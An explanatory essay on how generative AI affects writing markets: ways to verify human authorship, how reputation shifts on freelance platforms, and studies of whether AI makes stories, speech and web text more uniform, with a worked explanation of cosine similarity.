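An honest writer and a cheat can sign the same statement with equal ease. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark, which writers can put on their books, relies largely on the author's word. O'Keefe had likewise asked O'Connor Mertens whether she used AI, and her agency's contract prohibits it. Such promises deter cheating only through the risk of getting caught. If a cheat stands to gain $20,000 and would lose $50,000 if caught, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 40 percent before the promise deters her, and a detector that a careful cheat can evade won't catch her that often. But a certificate does make a lie easier to punish.

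Disclosure rules have a worse problem, because they put honest writers at a disadvantage. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text, but readers rate work lower when they know a machine made it, and the romance author Coral Hart advises others to keep quiet, according to *Entangled Text*. The rules can also change how people work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of creators who expected a lay audience to learn that they had used AI. They contributed less themselves and left more to the program, because they thought the audience would give them little credit.

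Writers disagree about what the rules should be. In October 2026 the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, withdrew from its own Ethical AI Charter about a week after launching it, following a backlash from members (The Bookseller, *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*).

A program can write drafts too, which limits their value as proof, even though an honest novelist already has them. At 1.3 cents a page, eleven versions of a 300-page novel cost about $43. A file history that records each day's typing over two years is much harder to fake, though a patient cheat could retype a machine's text. Such a history can also hurt an author who used AI for something minor, since a trace in a file may not show what the program did. Writers who never expected an accusation may not have kept many records. Orélien abandoned his promised file before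 Boréal broke with him, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). That looks bad for him, but it isn't proof, because an honest author might also find such a file impossible to complete.

Interviews come closer to meeting Spence's condition. Someone who spent three years on a novel can explain without preparation why they moved a chapter or how an earlier draft ended, whereas a cheat would have to study the book and invent its history. An interviewer could also ask for a new scene on the spot. Some good novelists speak poorly, so a publisher should treat a bad interview as weak evidence. An interview also takes an hour or more, which is reasonable before signing a contract but impossible for every letter an agent receives.

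Employers can similarly use tests that forbid AI, or hire someone for a short trial, as Galdin and Silbert suggest. But strict rules may keep some people away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study which found that after Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, banned AI-generated answers, the answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

Better scoring of written applications is unlikely to be enough. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) argues mathematically that every scoring rule loses its value as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate what they submit. A strong application then increasingly reflects the applicant's skill at manipulation. The result applies to rules based on what applicants report, so it does not rule out assessing them by watching them work.

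### Known names and newcomers

Readers who can't learn much from a text may rely on the writer's reputation instead, as clients on Freelancer.com seem to have done. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to clients as a price $28 lower before ChatGPT and $46 lower in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and replies from clients grew 22 percent stronger after the AI tool appeared, and they warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

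Reputation is a poor replacement for the lost signal. In Galdin and Silbert's model, what clients can see about a freelancer, including reputation, explains only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. A talented beginner has no reviews, and her letter no longer helps her much.

But in the same data, clients still seem to have considered beginners after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers who had never won a job on the site sent 12.5 percent of applications before the release and 20.7 percent after it. Their share of the applications that clients probably considered grew slightly faster proportionally, from 8 to 15 percent. The study doesn't report how often beginners were hired.

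Siddiq and Zhang's study of Upwork also suggests the opposite about reputation, since they found that skills, credentials and reputation together became less important to clients in the work most exposed to AI. Their data run to 2026, while the Freelancer.com studies end in 2023 and 2024. Clients may first have looked for people with a proven record and later decided that anyone with a chatbot was good enough. The platforms and methods also differ, so this is only a guess.

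Agents and editors in publishing have a stronger reason to favour known names, because they are choosing someone whose books they may sell for decades. Suspicion of newcomers also looks rational, since Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text much more often in books by new authors than in those by established ones. Agents would not have taken on most of those new authors' books, but an agent who thinks her submissions follow the same pattern will trust any first novel less, even one written without AI.

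An established novelist can point to books she published before ChatGPT. A beginner can't, but she can get someone to vouch for her, such as a teacher who watched the novel develop or a writing group that heard it chapter by chapter. That works well for graduates of writing programmes and people who already know other writers. It is less help to someone who wrote a novel alone and sent it to an agent she had never met.

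## Whether writing becomes more alike

A program that helps many novelists with their submissions can improve each text and still leave an agent's whole pile less varied. Suppose ten people write stories about the sea, each with a different plot, and four of the plots are weak. A program offers those four writers the same decent plot, about a mutiny, and they use it. Their stories get better, but the ten stories now have only seven plots between them. Each of the four made a sensible choice, and only someone who reads the whole set will notice the loss.

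### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that AI ideas can make stories more alike. The study recruited 293 people in Britain, not selected for writing skill, to write eight-sentence stories about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

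| Change compared with writers working alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suits its audience, could become a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Before writing, participants took a creativity test in which they named ten words as different in meaning as possible. People who did badly on it gained the most from the ideas. Readers found the stories these people wrote with up to five ideas as much as 26.6 percent better written and 22.6 percent more enjoyable. That put them about level with the stories of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

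Readers could find the stories more novel even though the stories were more alike, because each reader saw only two on each topic and so would seldom have seen the same borrowed idea twice.

The study's design may have exaggerated the effect. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023), everyone writing about the sea got their ideas from the same one-sentence request to GPT-4 and couldn't change that request. Writers also earned no more for a better or more original story.

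### Measuring how alike two texts are

To compare stories, researchers use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

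Suppose a simple model gives each text two numbers, one for how much it is about water and one for how much it is about theft.

| Text | Water | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| A: Time is a river that carries off our years | 4 | 3 |
| B: Time is a flood that robs every house | 3 | 4 |
| C: Time is a thief | 0 | 5 |

Each list has length 5, so the similarity of A and B is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A and C score 0.6, B and C score 0.8, and the average for the three pairs is 0.79. If the third writer replaces the thief with a river like the one in A, the average rises to 0.97.

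Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and the score can reflect things other than ideas, such as length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared 20,000 long Reddit comments with one another using only the first 10 words of each, then using the first 150. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968. A study that ignores length could therefore report that writing is becoming more alike when people have only started writing longer texts.

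Liu and Shu also rechecked the 293 short stories. With three different embedding models, the stories by writers who could get one AI idea were still more alike than the unaided ones, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. When they adjusted for length, the effect under one of the models shrank to 0.21 and fell just short of statistical significance.

A common correction reversed the result. It subtracts the stories' average embedding from each story's embedding and rescales the remainder to a standard length. Stories written with AI ideas lie close to the average, so little remains of them except noise, which the rescaling magnifies. Without that step, the original effect returned. The effect therefore seems real but isn't large.

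### Many models and one river

Writers may get similar ideas even if they use different models instead of all using GPT-4. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot use and collected 50 answers per model to each. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The models mostly chose a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

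Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In a test of 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors about time.

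But Jiang and colleagues did not give the same requests to people, who have also long compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped them because they suspected that most were machine-written.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. Human judges and three automatic methods all found the models' stories more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* covers far more models and requests, but this comparison with human writing is better evidence that models are less varied than people. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes one way AI stories are alike. An older and smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote stories for many different countries, and in most of them the main character revives a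 local community that has lost its former glory.

Asking models to be more original makes their answers only somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent at best, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little.

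Giving the model different starting material seems to work better. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), detailed prompts with invented author biographies cut the average similarity of AI fiction from 0.68 to 0.58. Stories based on the same biography still scored 0.71, so much of the variety probably came from the biographies. A novelist could add the same kind of variety by including her own memories in the prompt.

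### Writers who can edit

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use a model more as they would at home. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half had a chatbot running GPT-5 mini and could ask it for anything. Half of each group could earn a bonus for technical quality, and the rest for originality.

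Most people with the chatbot asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and the stories often opened with "I woke up". People then rewrote them, which restored much, but not all, of the variety. The originality bonus made the pitches written with AI clearly more varied but somewhat lowered their technical quality. The stories also became more varied, though the change could be due to chance. Neither group of AI users produced work as varied as that of people writing alone. Experienced AI users relied more on the suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so practice with chatbots may not reduce the similarity.

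Not every experiment finds that AI makes writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), allowing students to use AI raised the machine-written share of their essays from about 7 to 29 percent, according to a detector. The essays made better use of evidence and had a clearer style, but they did not become more similar. Perhaps 29 percent is too little to have that effect, or the students supplied enough of their own ideas to prevent it.

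### Published writing and everyday speech

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but people now come across AI-generated text every day. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of webpages containing such text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25 percent by August 2026.

It is hard to show that writing outside the laboratory has become more uniform. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals' comments on another changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which should have removed any real trend in content, but they still got 81 percent of the reported difference. When they corrected for length, the difference disappeared. They also found no increase in similarity among 575,000 answers posted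 up to March 2024 on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

They then reviewed 31 studies of this kind and judged that six of the 12 comparing different periods were at risk of the same mistake. Those six could still be right, but their authors would need to check.

Wording may also become more alike while ideas do not. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The code grew more alike in its wording, but not in how contestants approached the problems. Code isn't prose, but its wording and ideas are easier to separate. In science, however, the range of ideas may be narrowing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank.

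*Echoes of Automation* (2025) found that news articles written with AI used a richer vocabulary at both local and major outlets. Local articles, which usually have the weaker vocabulary, gained more, so the gap narrowed, as it did with the short stories.

Chatbots have affected speech too. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined unscripted talk in 824,634 podcast episodes. They compared the use of words that ChatGPT overuses with an expected level, based on a blend of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above the expected level, then fell to 15 percent below it as people came to recognise it as a chatbot's word. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

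An experiment with 496 people provides good evidence that speakers pick up words from chatbots. After a short picture game with a chatbot, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word for an object (such as "mug" instead of "cup") 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. But sharing a few words doesn't make conversations alike, and the decline of "delve" suggests that people stop using a borrowed word once it embarrasses them.

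### Whether sameness makes writing worth less

Books that are more alike may be worth just as much to their readers. Romance readers expect the couple to end up together, and general readers' liking for easy prose suggests that many don't want surprising sentences either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that some people who generate their own fiction with ChatGPT repeatedly ask for variations on the same story.

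The best evidence about familiar forms comes from fan fiction. In *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, Jing, DeDeo and colleagues (2019) analysed 671,908 stories from a free website. They scored a story as novel if its mix of topics was far from the average of recent stories about the same characters. This score does not measure merit, and one of the highest-scoring stories repeats "I am Groot" 437 times. More novel stories tended to get fewer views and likes, but a larger share of the people who opened them liked them.

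People who open a strange story may already enjoy strange stories. The second result also disappeared when the team measured novelty by words instead of topics. Still, the study suggests that a loss of variety would hurt most readers only a little but a minority quite a lot.

Optimists can reply that if machines make ordinary writing plentiful, distinctive writing becomes scarce and should earn more. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this with producers who earn less when others make the same thing. As a simplified example, suppose 88 readers want cosy mysteries, 10 want ghost stories and 2 want novels in verse, and 30 writers share them. If all 30 write mysteries, each gets about 3 readers, but the first to switch to ghost stories gets all 10. Others follow until there are 27 mystery writers and 3 ghost-story writers, with just over 3 readers each.

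Competition has restored some variety, but nobody writes for the two readers who like verse, because a writer can get three by writing something else. One mystery writer could switch to verse without depriving anyone, since 26 other mystery writers would remain. Raghavan similarly proves that competition increases variety but leaves less than would be best for everyone.

Jo and Raghavan's trials support part of this, since people did write more varied pitches when originality was rewarded. There is much less evidence that originality is rewarded in practice. AI novels that sell well reuse rare phrases from older books more often than prize-winning novels do. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found that AI improved the writing in university applications, yet applicants who used it got in less often than similar applicants who did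 not. Admissions officers may have been penalizing the use of AI, which the university had banned, rather than essays that were too alike.

Readers also have to find original work before they can pay for it. The fan fiction site was free and had little advertising, yet novel stories still drew fewer readers. On the web, AI text is least common on the pages most central to the network of links. Links may therefore still lead readers to human writing, but mostly on already well-known sites, which helps newcomers little.

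There is the least evidence on whether new writers will be able to become original. Doshi and Hauser's results suggest that beginners who lack ideas have the most to gain from borrowing them, perhaps at the stage when they would otherwise learn to find their own. The decline in freelance work also gives new writers fewer chances to be paid while practising. Still, the 124,305 authors in Jing and colleagues' fan fiction data mostly gave their work away, so some people will write strange things without being paid. But a novel that takes three years is much harder to write unpaid than a short story that takes a few evenings.
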